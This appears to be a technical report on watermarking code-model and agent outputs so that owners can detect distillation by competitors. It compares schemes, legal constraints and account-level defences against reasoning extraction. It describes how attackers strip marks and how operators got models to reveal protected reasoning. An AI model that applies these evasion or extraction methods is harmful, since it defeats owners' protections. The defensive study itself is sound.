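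Wang and colleagues' weaker attacker knew only that a watermark existed. The stronger attacker knew the five kinds of substitution but not which groups were in use. It identified marked actions poorly, and its changes lowered the trajectories' quality score from 0.877 to 0.514. But neither attacker had the full list of 101 groups, and the researchers trained no students on the cleaned records. With the list, an attacker could turn every copy-and-delete pair back into a move. Wang and colleagues also copied two larger models, one of them from another family, into Qwen3-4B. They report how well the copies worked but not whether they carried the mark.

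### One extra command

ActHook, the scheme by Meng and colleagues, adds an action instead of replacing one. An unmarked agent might create `test_dates.py` and run it. A marked agent also runs `ls -la` between those two steps to check that the file exists. The final patch is the same.

The researchers designed ActHook for people who publish datasets of trajectories. They mark 5% of the records and add a secret phrase to each marked record's prompt, such as "It is a thorny Issue." A model trained on the dataset learns to make the extra check when the prompt contains the phrase. The verifier gives the suspect model tasks with and without the phrase and compares how often it makes the check.

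Among the schemes in this section tested on trained students, ActHook has the best evidence for coding agents. The students trained on 2,000 trajectories of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working on bugs in real software projects, and were tested on tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from public Python projects. The table gives the results for students based on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The detection rates allow 1% false positives and are based on a single task, which the verifier ran eight times with the phrase and eight times without. The last three columns give the chance that a marked student scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

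| Mark | Tasks solved by the student | Detected | Score | Score after rewording | Score from summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | | | | |
| Inspect the workspace, for example with `pwd` | 12.3% | 41% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| `ls -la` after creating a file | 12.7% | 62% | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| `2>&1` at the end of each command | Not reported | 1.5% | 0.53 | Not tested | Not tested |

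The last mark, adapted from CodeMark, changes how commands are written rather than which commands the agent runs. The students hardly learned it from 100 marked trajectories, so ToSyn-style marks inside an agent's commands may also need far more data than marks in its choice of actions.

For the rewording column, another model rewrote the trajectories before training, with instructions to remove any watermark. The test then found almost no difference in file checks between answers with and without the phrase, mostly because students had begun to make the check without the phrase as well. They had apparently learned the check but not its link to the phrase. A test that compared the students with other models might still have detected them.

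The summary column covers suspect models whose operators show only a sentence about each action. The mark was still easy to find in these models, and model size affected detection more than this restriction did. Students with 3 billion parameters scored between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing, while those with 14 billion scored about 0.87 for the file check and almost 1 for the workspace check. Further training on clean data began to weaken the mark noticeably once the new data exceeded 60% of the original amount, but the researchers measured this only for web-search agents.

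They also tested two ways an attacker might look for the secret phrase, one based on how natural each prompt sounds and the other on grouping similar prompts. Neither worked. They did not test counting repeated sentences, which should easily find a sentence that appears word for word in 100 of 2,000 prompts.

An API owner cannot use the phrase, because customers write their own prompts. The owner could instead make the agent run `ls -la` after every new file, much as ToSyn always writes `list()`, and compare the suspect model with control models. Nobody has tested this version. Each task would take customers slightly more time and money. How often ordinary agents run the command anyway would matter again, because Meng and colleagues chose checks that such agents already make.

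### Signing a log is a different job

Several other schemes mark an agent's actions to show who produced a trajectory. Their verifier has the log itself and can check it for an exact secret pattern. A verifier testing whether a model was trained on the log sees only new trajectories, on new tasks. The model must therefore have learned to reproduce the mark on those tasks, and it may never learn an exact code spread over one set of files.

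*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks the trajectories of coding agents by varying how an agent reads files. For example, an agent about to open all of `parser.py` might open only a section of it, or the reverse. A secret key and the file's name determine which form encodes which bit, and a batch of trajectories together encodes one of 64 six-bit labels. A second layer inserts read-only commands, called seals, that depend on the steps around them, so if someone later edits the log, nearby seals no longer match.

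Zeng and colleagues tested this with three agent programs and three language models. They recovered the right label in all 27 batches and detected at least 95.5% of single edits. Agents with both layers solved 26.9% of their tasks, compared with 26.3% for agents without them. The tests assume an attacker who knows the method and the public settings but not the key, and who makes one attempt at editing a published log. They did not test training a model on the logs.

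A student might still learn part of the first layer. The rule appears to treat a given filename the same way each time, so a student could learn it for names that occur in thousands of projects, such as `__init__.py`. Most names would occur too rarely for this. *TrajMark* would be more useful if a competitor's training data leaked. The label could then show that the data contained the owner's trajectories, although it would not show that a model had learned from them.

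Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, also embed an identifier in a trajectory. They have the agent state how likely it is to take each possible next step, then use a key to choose a step while preserving those probabilities overall. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the mark in the tendency of certain actions to follow others, so the mark can survive gaps in the log. Such a tendency seems easier for a student model to learn than an identifier, but the scheme's stated purpose is to verify trajectories.

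### Marks in written reasoning

Reasoning often runs to thousands of tokens for a short program, and much of it is ordinary prose, where token watermarks work better. *TextSeal* is a watermark of this kind from Meta. It builds on Gumbel-max, in which the key and the preceding tokens give every candidate token $v$ a random-looking number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token a probability of $p_v$, the software picks the token with the highest value of

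$$R_v^{1/p_v}.$$

Averaged over the random numbers, each token still appears with the probability the model assigned it. The detector recomputes $R$ for each token in a text. These values average 0.5 in unmarked text. In marked text, they average 0.67 for tokens chosen from two equally likely options, but only 0.503 for tokens that had a probability of 99%. Highly predictable code therefore remains as hard to mark as before.

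With one key, Gumbel-max gives the same answer every time a customer repeats a prompt. TextSeal switches randomly between two keys to restore some variety. Its detector adds up the evidence for both keys, giving more weight to uncertain tokens.

To test whether student models inherit the mark, the researchers had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,352 of its marked solutions. They then fed those solutions through the student and recorded the student's most likely token at each point. The test for the mark gave a p-value of about $10^{-110}$. Such a strong result requires the student's weights and the text it trained on, so an owner that has stored its answers could run this test on a competitor's openly released model, but not on one behind an API. Rewording the reasoning before training also weakens the mark, as the WM-Basin tests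 showed.

For code, the researchers checked only the quality of the watermarked model's own answers. At the lower of two temperatures, it solved 93.3% of HumanEval problems, compared with 97.0% without the watermark, a difference of six problems. They attribute the failures to missing import lines, without which the programs do not run, and consider the difference within normal variation between runs.

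Another way to mark reasoning is to plant a meaningless equation in it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* describes a second model that rewrites a tenth of the API's reasoning and inserts an equation such as `x137 = 666`. The verifier later prompts the suspect model with `x137 =` and checks whether it answers 666. The trigger for this backdoor is in the API's answers, so a customer collects it without having to send it in a query. That avoids the weakness that made CodeGenGuard's mark disappear when student models trained on written answers.

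The researchers trained three student models on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and compared their own watermark with older ones. The table shows how often each test detected a watermarked student model from 20 questions.

| Watermark | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | False alarms | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 88.8% |
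| Planted equation | 100% | 99% | 100% | 0% to 2% | 91.0% |
| Synonyms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% to 100% | 88.8% |
| Green list | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0% to 1% | 71.2% |
| GINSEW | 6% | 4% | 8% | 7% to 16% | 69.0% |

The synonym test also gave a positive result for nearly every innocent student, again because the natural rate was wrong. Twenty questions are too few to test the green list fairly, since Sander and colleagues needed around 10,000. Twenty are enough for the planted equation because an innocent model would almost never answer 666. The teacher's accuracy rose because the larger rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

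The attacker in these experiments knows that reasoning may carry a mark but not what the mark is. Rewording the traces with a paraphrasing program made the mark easier to detect. Deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign failed to remove it and badly damaged the student model. This deletion would be unusable on code, because it would destroy every assignment. But an attacker who counted unusual strings would soon notice the same equation in a tenth of the answers. The owner could use many different equations, but the student would then train on fewer examples of each.

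The researchers did not test the mark on code. `x137 = 666` would look less odd in reasoning about a program than in the solution to a word problem about apples, but the rewriting model would have to keep it out of the program. A competitor could also discard the reasoning and train only on the final answers. On the school mathematics problems, the Llama-3.2-3B student solved 57.7% after training on full solutions but only 5.2% after training on final answers alone. The drop would probably be smaller for code, because the final answer is a whole program, which contains much of the method.

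### Ending with a question

*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) watermarks the way a model converses. A hidden instruction tells the API's model to end its answer with a question about what the user is trying to do. Student models trained on these answers tend to ask such questions even without the instruction.

The researchers trained 63 student models from three families on answers from a teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how often each model ended its answers with a question. For the last column, a program reworded the customers' prompts before the teacher answered them. The students' figures in that column are derived from the published retention rates.

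| Model | No mark | Question in about a fifth of answers | Question in nearly every answer | The same, with reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama teacher | 0.2% | 18% | 91% | 60% |
| Gemma student | 0.0% | 16% | 81% | About 48% |
| OLMo student | 0.7% | 32% | 74% | About 55% |
| Qwen student | 1.7% | 16% | 41% | About 18% |

The students inherited 88.9%, 80.9% and 45.2% of the teacher's stronger mark. A version that added phrases such as "In practice, this works best when" instead of questions also passed to all three families, but it appeared in only 7% to 12% of the students' answers. Twenty people who talked to marked and unmarked versions rated them about equally.

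Rewording the prompts is a mild attack. A competitor is more likely to rewrite the answers, which Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues left for future work. The competitor could remove the stronger mark by deleting any final sentence that ends in a question mark. Innocent models are also more likely to show the mark than the first column suggests, because the students tested there started as base models with little training in conversation, whereas many commercial assistants already end their answers with a question or an offer of help.

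The training and test prompts included programming tasks, but the paper's main results do not separate them from the rest. Someone who wants a code model may keep only the code from each answer, in which case the student is not trained on the questions.

### When only the patch comes back

All these marks depend on what the customer can see. Wang and colleagues surveyed 29 commercial agent platforms and found that 24 showed the agent's tool calls, mainly for billing, but hid its reasoning and the tools' results. Marks on actions would still reach customers of those platforms. Other services run the agent on their own computers and return only a patch, so a competitor that trains on the patches cannot pick up marks in the agent's reasoning or commands.

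The owner then has to mark the patch itself, which offers far fewer places for a mark. The 7-billion-parameter students in Meng and colleagues' experiments took about 50 turns per bug, each a chance to vary an action, while the resulting patch may change only a few lines. If one patch in 20 creates an empty list, 10,000 patches contain only about 500 examples of `list()`. Reviewers may also reject `list()` in a project that uses `[]` everywhere else. The accompanying commit message and explanation are prose and could carry a token watermark, but a competitor can easily leave them out.

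Coding agents remove one earlier obstacle to marking code, because an agent has access to the customer's whole project. It can check the conditions for each substitution, apply only the safe substitutions and rerun the project's tests before it submits the patch.

Hidden reasoning may still be worth marking, since the marking has no downside for the customer and the reasoning sometimes leaks. In the July operation that OpenAI described, the operators got a model to write out protected reasoning in plain text. A token watermark would have survived if the model had copied the reasoning exactly, but a planted equation would have been more likely to survive paraphrasing.

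The same gap exists on the suspect's side. A student model may have learned to check every new file with `ls -la`, but the verifier cannot see this if the model's operator returns only patches. If the weights are openly released, the verifier can run the model in its own agent software and record every command. That software must offer suitable tools, since a model cannot show a preference for copying and deleting a file instead of moving it if `MoveFile` is its only tool.

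## Deciding whether to deploy a watermark and how to use a positive result

A watermark deters copying only if a competitor expects detection to cost more than the copy is worth. For a competitor who weighs nothing but expected money, the condition is

$$P_{\text{detect}} \times P_{\text{sanction}} \times L > G.$$

Here $P_{\text{detect}}$ is the chance that the owner detects the copying, $P_{\text{sanction}}$ is the chance that detection leads to a sanction, $L$ is the loss from the sanction, and $G$ is the gain from copying.

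Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying a model saves a company $20 million, the owner has a 50% chance of detecting it, and 10% of detections lead to a sanction. The sanction must then cost the company more than $400 million to deter it. A watermark that detected every copy would lower that threshold to $200 million. Raising the chance that a detection leads to a sanction from 10% to 40% would lower it to $100 million with the same watermark.

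### What is known about each term

A watermark deters a competitor only if the competitor believes it is there, but announcing it also warns them to remove the watermark from the model's answers before training on them. A reasonable compromise is to announce that the code carries a watermark and keep the key secret. Even then, the chance of detection is zero if the competitor uses the copied model only internally, and highest if they publish the weights.

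The chance of a sanction depends first on the model owner's contract. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, explains that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the distillation they detected as a breach of their terms of service. But a company that bought a model's answers from a reseller may never have accepted those terms.

Industry custom also weakens the owner's case. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation from closed APIs a long-standing grey area and notes that the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 learned partly from closed models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, he first replied that AI companies generally distil.

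Governments can add pressure, but the White House memorandum and the joint advisory of 2026 are accusations rather than penalties. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September as lacking factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. According to a commentary in Lawfare, the US government probably lacks the leverage to change much in China. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI has called on Congress to legislate and tighten export controls.

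An owner can close accounts without anyone's help, but this does little to hinder a determined competitor. When Anthropic banned accounts, other accounts replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

The gain from copying is just as uncertain. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. An owner can roughly estimate the gain from copying its own model by training one student with the API's answers and another without them, then working out what it would cost to close the gap another way.

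Deterrence is therefore most plausible against a company that accepted the owner's terms, sells its model openly and has assets or customers that the owner's courts can reach. Moonshot is harder to deter. It publishes the weights of its Kimi models, which makes them easy to test, but an American owner has few ways to penalize a Chinese company after a positive result.

### What a positive result proves

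Chang and colleagues draw a narrow conclusion from their test. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect model's answers contain no information about the owner's key. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the model must have trained on text marked with that key, because information about the key could have reached it only through that text.

That conclusion doesn't depend on who collected the text. Besides resellers and public code, the mark may have come from another model that had already inherited it. Interconnects describes Nvidia's latest Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. If one of those models carried a mark from an American API, Nemotron could show a trace of it even if Nvidia had never used that API.

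An accusation usually contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model learned from marked text | A positive test, with suitable control models or decoy keys |
| The company collected the text from the API | Account records, such as network addresses and payment details |
| The company broke an agreement | The terms in force at the time, and proof that the company or its agent accepted them |
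| The copying harmed the owner | Evidence of what the model could do without the answers, and of lost sales |

A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean there is a 99% probability that the model is a copy. Suppose an owner tests 100 models, five of which are copies. If the test detects 60% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of the other models, the owner should expect three correct positives and about one false one, so roughly a quarter of the positives would be wrong. Repeating the test with new prompts would catch most errors due to chance, but not those caused by badly chosen controls.

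### Marks from public code

The strength of an innocently inherited mark depends on how much public code carries it. Take the earlier rates for `list()`, 15% in unmarked models and 95% in a student trained only on marked code, and suppose that the owner's API wrote 3% of the public Python functions that create an empty list. A model trained on public code would then write `list()` at a rate of about

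$$0.15 + 0.03 \times (0.95 - 0.15) = 0.174.$$

With about 6,100 opportunities from this model and the same number from older controls, the test would have a 90% chance of a positive result at the 0.01 threshold. A large enough test could therefore implicate every company that trains on recent public code.

Decoy keys would not prevent this, because the model has learned the owner's mark. Controls trained on equally recent public code would help, and so would checking the size of the excess. If the use of `list()` grows in proportion to the share of marked code in the training data, a suspect model that writes `list()` 35% of the time must have been trained on marked code in at least a quarter of the relevant examples. A 3% share from public code could not explain that, and the owner can estimate the public share by tracking how often `list()` appears in new repositories after marking begins,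 although other changes in programming style will affect the count.

A small excess is harder to interpret because it could come from public code or from a competitor who mixed the API's answers with a lot of other data. Without account records, the owner should not accuse anyone based on a small excess.

### Forged marks and leaked keys

Anyone who learns the key can add the mark to other code. A saboteur could publish thousands of marked programs, hoping a rival will train on them, and a company that did copy the model could claim to be the victim of such sabotage. If the mark is a fixed substitution, the saboteur may not need a leaked key, because the pattern is visible in the model's answers.

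Changing the key from time to time limits the damage from a leak, because a leaked key then casts doubt only on the period after it came into use. It also gives the verifier a way to check the test. A model that finished training in March cannot have learned a key that the owner first used in April, so a positive result for the April key would reveal a fault in the test.

Frequent changes weaken the mark, though. If the owner writes `list()` for six months and `[]` for the next six, a student trained on the whole year's answers learns a mixture. With a green list, each key marks only part of the data. An owner who expects competitors to collect answers for several months should keep each key for at least that long.

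### Proving a secret test to someone else

The owner's word that it chose `list()` before testing the suspect is weak evidence, but publishing the choice in advance would help attackers remove the mark. A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. Before marking any answers, the owner calculates

$$c = \text{SHA-256}(r \,\|\, k \,\|\, d),$$

where $k$ is the key, $d$ is a description of the marking method and the planned test, $r$ is a long random number, and $\|$ means that the owner joins them together. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. The owner publishes $c$ with a date and keeps the rest secret. Later it shows $r$, $k$ and $d$ to an expert, who recalculates $c$ and checks that it matches.

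The random number matters because some keys are easy to guess. With only 220 possible sets of three substitutions, an attacker who knew $d$ could try them all in a fraction of a second.

An owner could secretly commit to all 220 sets and later reveal whichever fits the suspect best, because one commitment does not prove that there were no others. To rule this out, the owner should number its commitments in a public log or file them with one outside party, who can confirm how many there were.

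The outside party should also collect the suspect model's answers and control the comparison. It can remove the models' names before anyone counts the substitutions, so that whoever judges unclear cases doesn't know which answers came from the suspect. If the suspect model is available only through an API, the saved answers may be the only evidence, because the model's operator can change it after hearing of the accusation. If the weights are public, both sides can repeat the test on the same files.

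The owner needs most of the following records before there is any dispute.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Dated commitments to every key and test plan | To show that the owner did not choose the pattern after seeing the suspect's answers |
| Dates, models and share of answers that carried each mark | To show that the suspect could have learned from them |
| A log of everyone with access to the key | To assess claims that someone forged the mark |
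| Control models, with their versions, settings and answers | To let an expert check the natural rate |
| Prompts and answers from suspicious accounts | To connect the text to a customer, and to allow the more sensitive tests |
| Every test run, including negative ones | To show how many models and substitutions the owner tried |
| The suspect's full answers, with dates and settings | To preserve the evidence if the model changes |

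Query logs can contain customers' private code. A model owner that has promised to delete them cannot keep them just because they might be useful in court.

Once an expert for the other side has seen the key, the owner should assume it is no longer secret and replace it. A company that uses its only key in a minor dispute may have no secret key left for a serious one.

### Defences that act before the copy exists

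Account-level defences reduce what a competitor can collect, and they don't depend on a court. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more specific claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens.

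A Chinese-language account, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes how the system works:

- **Access limits.** API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit Claude's conversation history on certain models, which blocks one way of making the model reveal its reasoning. Older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
- **Classifiers.** Two stages of automatic checks look for attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier thoughts. Anthropic puts the false positive rate below 0.1%.
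- **Penalties for repeated attempts.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests.

Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack. It acknowledged giving up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

The reported reduction is large, but Anthropic can count only the distillation that it recognises. The reduction also concerns reasoning, and any customer can still collect finished programs. In the company's own tests, a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summarised reasoning. The weaker student could therefore still fix most of the bugs. A watermark in the final code would address copying from finished programs,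 which these defences leave possible.

OpenAI reported a similar improvement in its internal tests, where attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, as O’Shei notes. 新智元 reports that the company sometimes bans tens of thousands of accounts in a week. O’Shei objects that honest customers pay for the reasoning and need it in order to notice when an agent goes wrong.

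Another approach alters the answers so that students learn less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) presented a method that made students considerably worse at mathematics than ordinary answers did, at the same teacher accuracy. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that after reinforcement learning, students trained on answers with low or mild alteration almost caught up with students trained on normal ones. Those levels had already lowered the teacher's performance by 10% and 30%. Lasting damage to the student required alteration that lowered the teacher's performance by 86%, which no paying customer would accept.

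Javaheri and colleagues also had a weak model rebuild full reasoning from the summaries that commercial APIs provide. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on the rebuilt reasoning did about as well as one trained on the original. OpenAI found that training on the exact reasoning still gave an advantage after light reinforcement learning. The results may differ because OpenAI's weaker students trained on the summaries themselves rather than on rebuilt reasoning, or because OpenAI tested coding and security while Javaheri and colleagues tested mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues also used students with at most 3 billion parameters.

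When a weak model rebuilds the reasoning, the student trains on that model's wording, so a token watermark in the original reasoning would probably not reach the student. The student usually still receives the final program unchanged.

These findings support putting account-level defences in place first, because they reduce the gain from copying immediately. A watermark helps only if the competitor releases a model, the mark survives and someone acts on the result.

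### Deployed watermarks and the law

Anthropic already watermarks Claude's text, although for a different purpose. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes the system as a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Like Gumbel-max, it uses a secret key and the preceding words in place of ordinary random numbers. In internal tests, Anthropic found no effect on the quality of Claude's writing.

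This watermark is weaker in code than in most prose because more of the tokens in code have to be exact. It can affect arbitrary choices, such as the wording of comments, but Anthropic expects a negligible effect on the code itself. Anthropic presents the watermark as evidence that Claude probably helped produce a text, not as a test for copied models. It would be a poor test for a copied code model because a competitor can delete the comments, and student models learn a watermark less well when it depends on several preceding tokens.

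According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers the API and the programming tool Claude Code. Text from six older models may not carry it reliably if the customer changes the temperature or related settings, which is easy to do through the API. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, researchers and the press, and warns that a positive result is "not fully conclusive".

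Limiting access to the detector improves security, because an attacker who could use it freely could rewrite marked text until the detector stopped finding the mark. An owner who wants both a public and a secret watermark should use separate keys, and could put the public mark in the prose and the secret one in the code.

Anthropic introduced its watermark to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The accompanying code of practice requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields.

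The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, exempt source code from the requirement to mark AI-generated content. The first draft of the code of practice, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), had listed ways of marking AI-generated code as an open question. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists source code, "broadly defined", among the exceptions, and Reed Smith adds output that one machine sends to another.

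According to William Fry, the guidelines treat source code as a technical product rather than as content that could mislead a reader. The firm expects the exemption for code to cover comments inside the code but not separate documentation or explanations. A coding API may therefore have to mark the explanation that accompanies a program, but not the program itself. A model owner who marks code to catch imitators does so by choice and cannot tell customers that Article 50(2) requires it.

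### A checklist

1. **Name the competitor you want to deter.** Write down how you would get access to its model and what you could do after a positive result. If the answer to either is "nothing", a watermark will not deter that competitor.
2. **Secure the accounts first.** Measure how much suspicious traffic remains after detection, bans and limits on reasoning. Include the cost to honest customers: even a false positive rate of 0.1% would block 1,000 of every million legitimate requests, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can pay for a blocked request without getting an answer.
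3. **Check that the mark reaches a student.** Run the distillation test and the attacking team's test on your own model. If the mark disappears while the copied skill remains, do not deploy it.
4. **Count the programs that the mark breaks.** Decide in advance how many failures a day you would accept, and give customers a way to report them.
5. **Count the smaller costs.** Longer forms such as `range(0, n)` add tokens, so bill customers for the unmarked version. Measure any delay, and ask programmers whether the marked code makes their reviews slower.
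6. **Decide what customers may know and refuse.** Tell them that the code carries a mark and whether it can identify them. Anthropic promises that its text watermark cannot, and a company that makes the same promise cannot give each account its own key. Customers with strict style rules or safety-critical software may need unmarked code, but a competitor will ask for it too, so check who receives it.
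7. **Prepare the evidence before the first marked answer.** Publish the commitment, restrict access to the key, choose the control models and agree with an outside expert on how to run the test.
8. **Set rules for a positive result.** Repeat the test with new prompts, estimate how much marked text the suspect saw, and compare that with what public code could explain. Then look for account records and give the suspect's makers a chance to respond before accusing them in public.
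9. **Set a date to review the mark.** Switch it off if it breaks more programs than you allowed, if students of your newest model no longer inherit it, or if nobody in the company would still act on a positive test.
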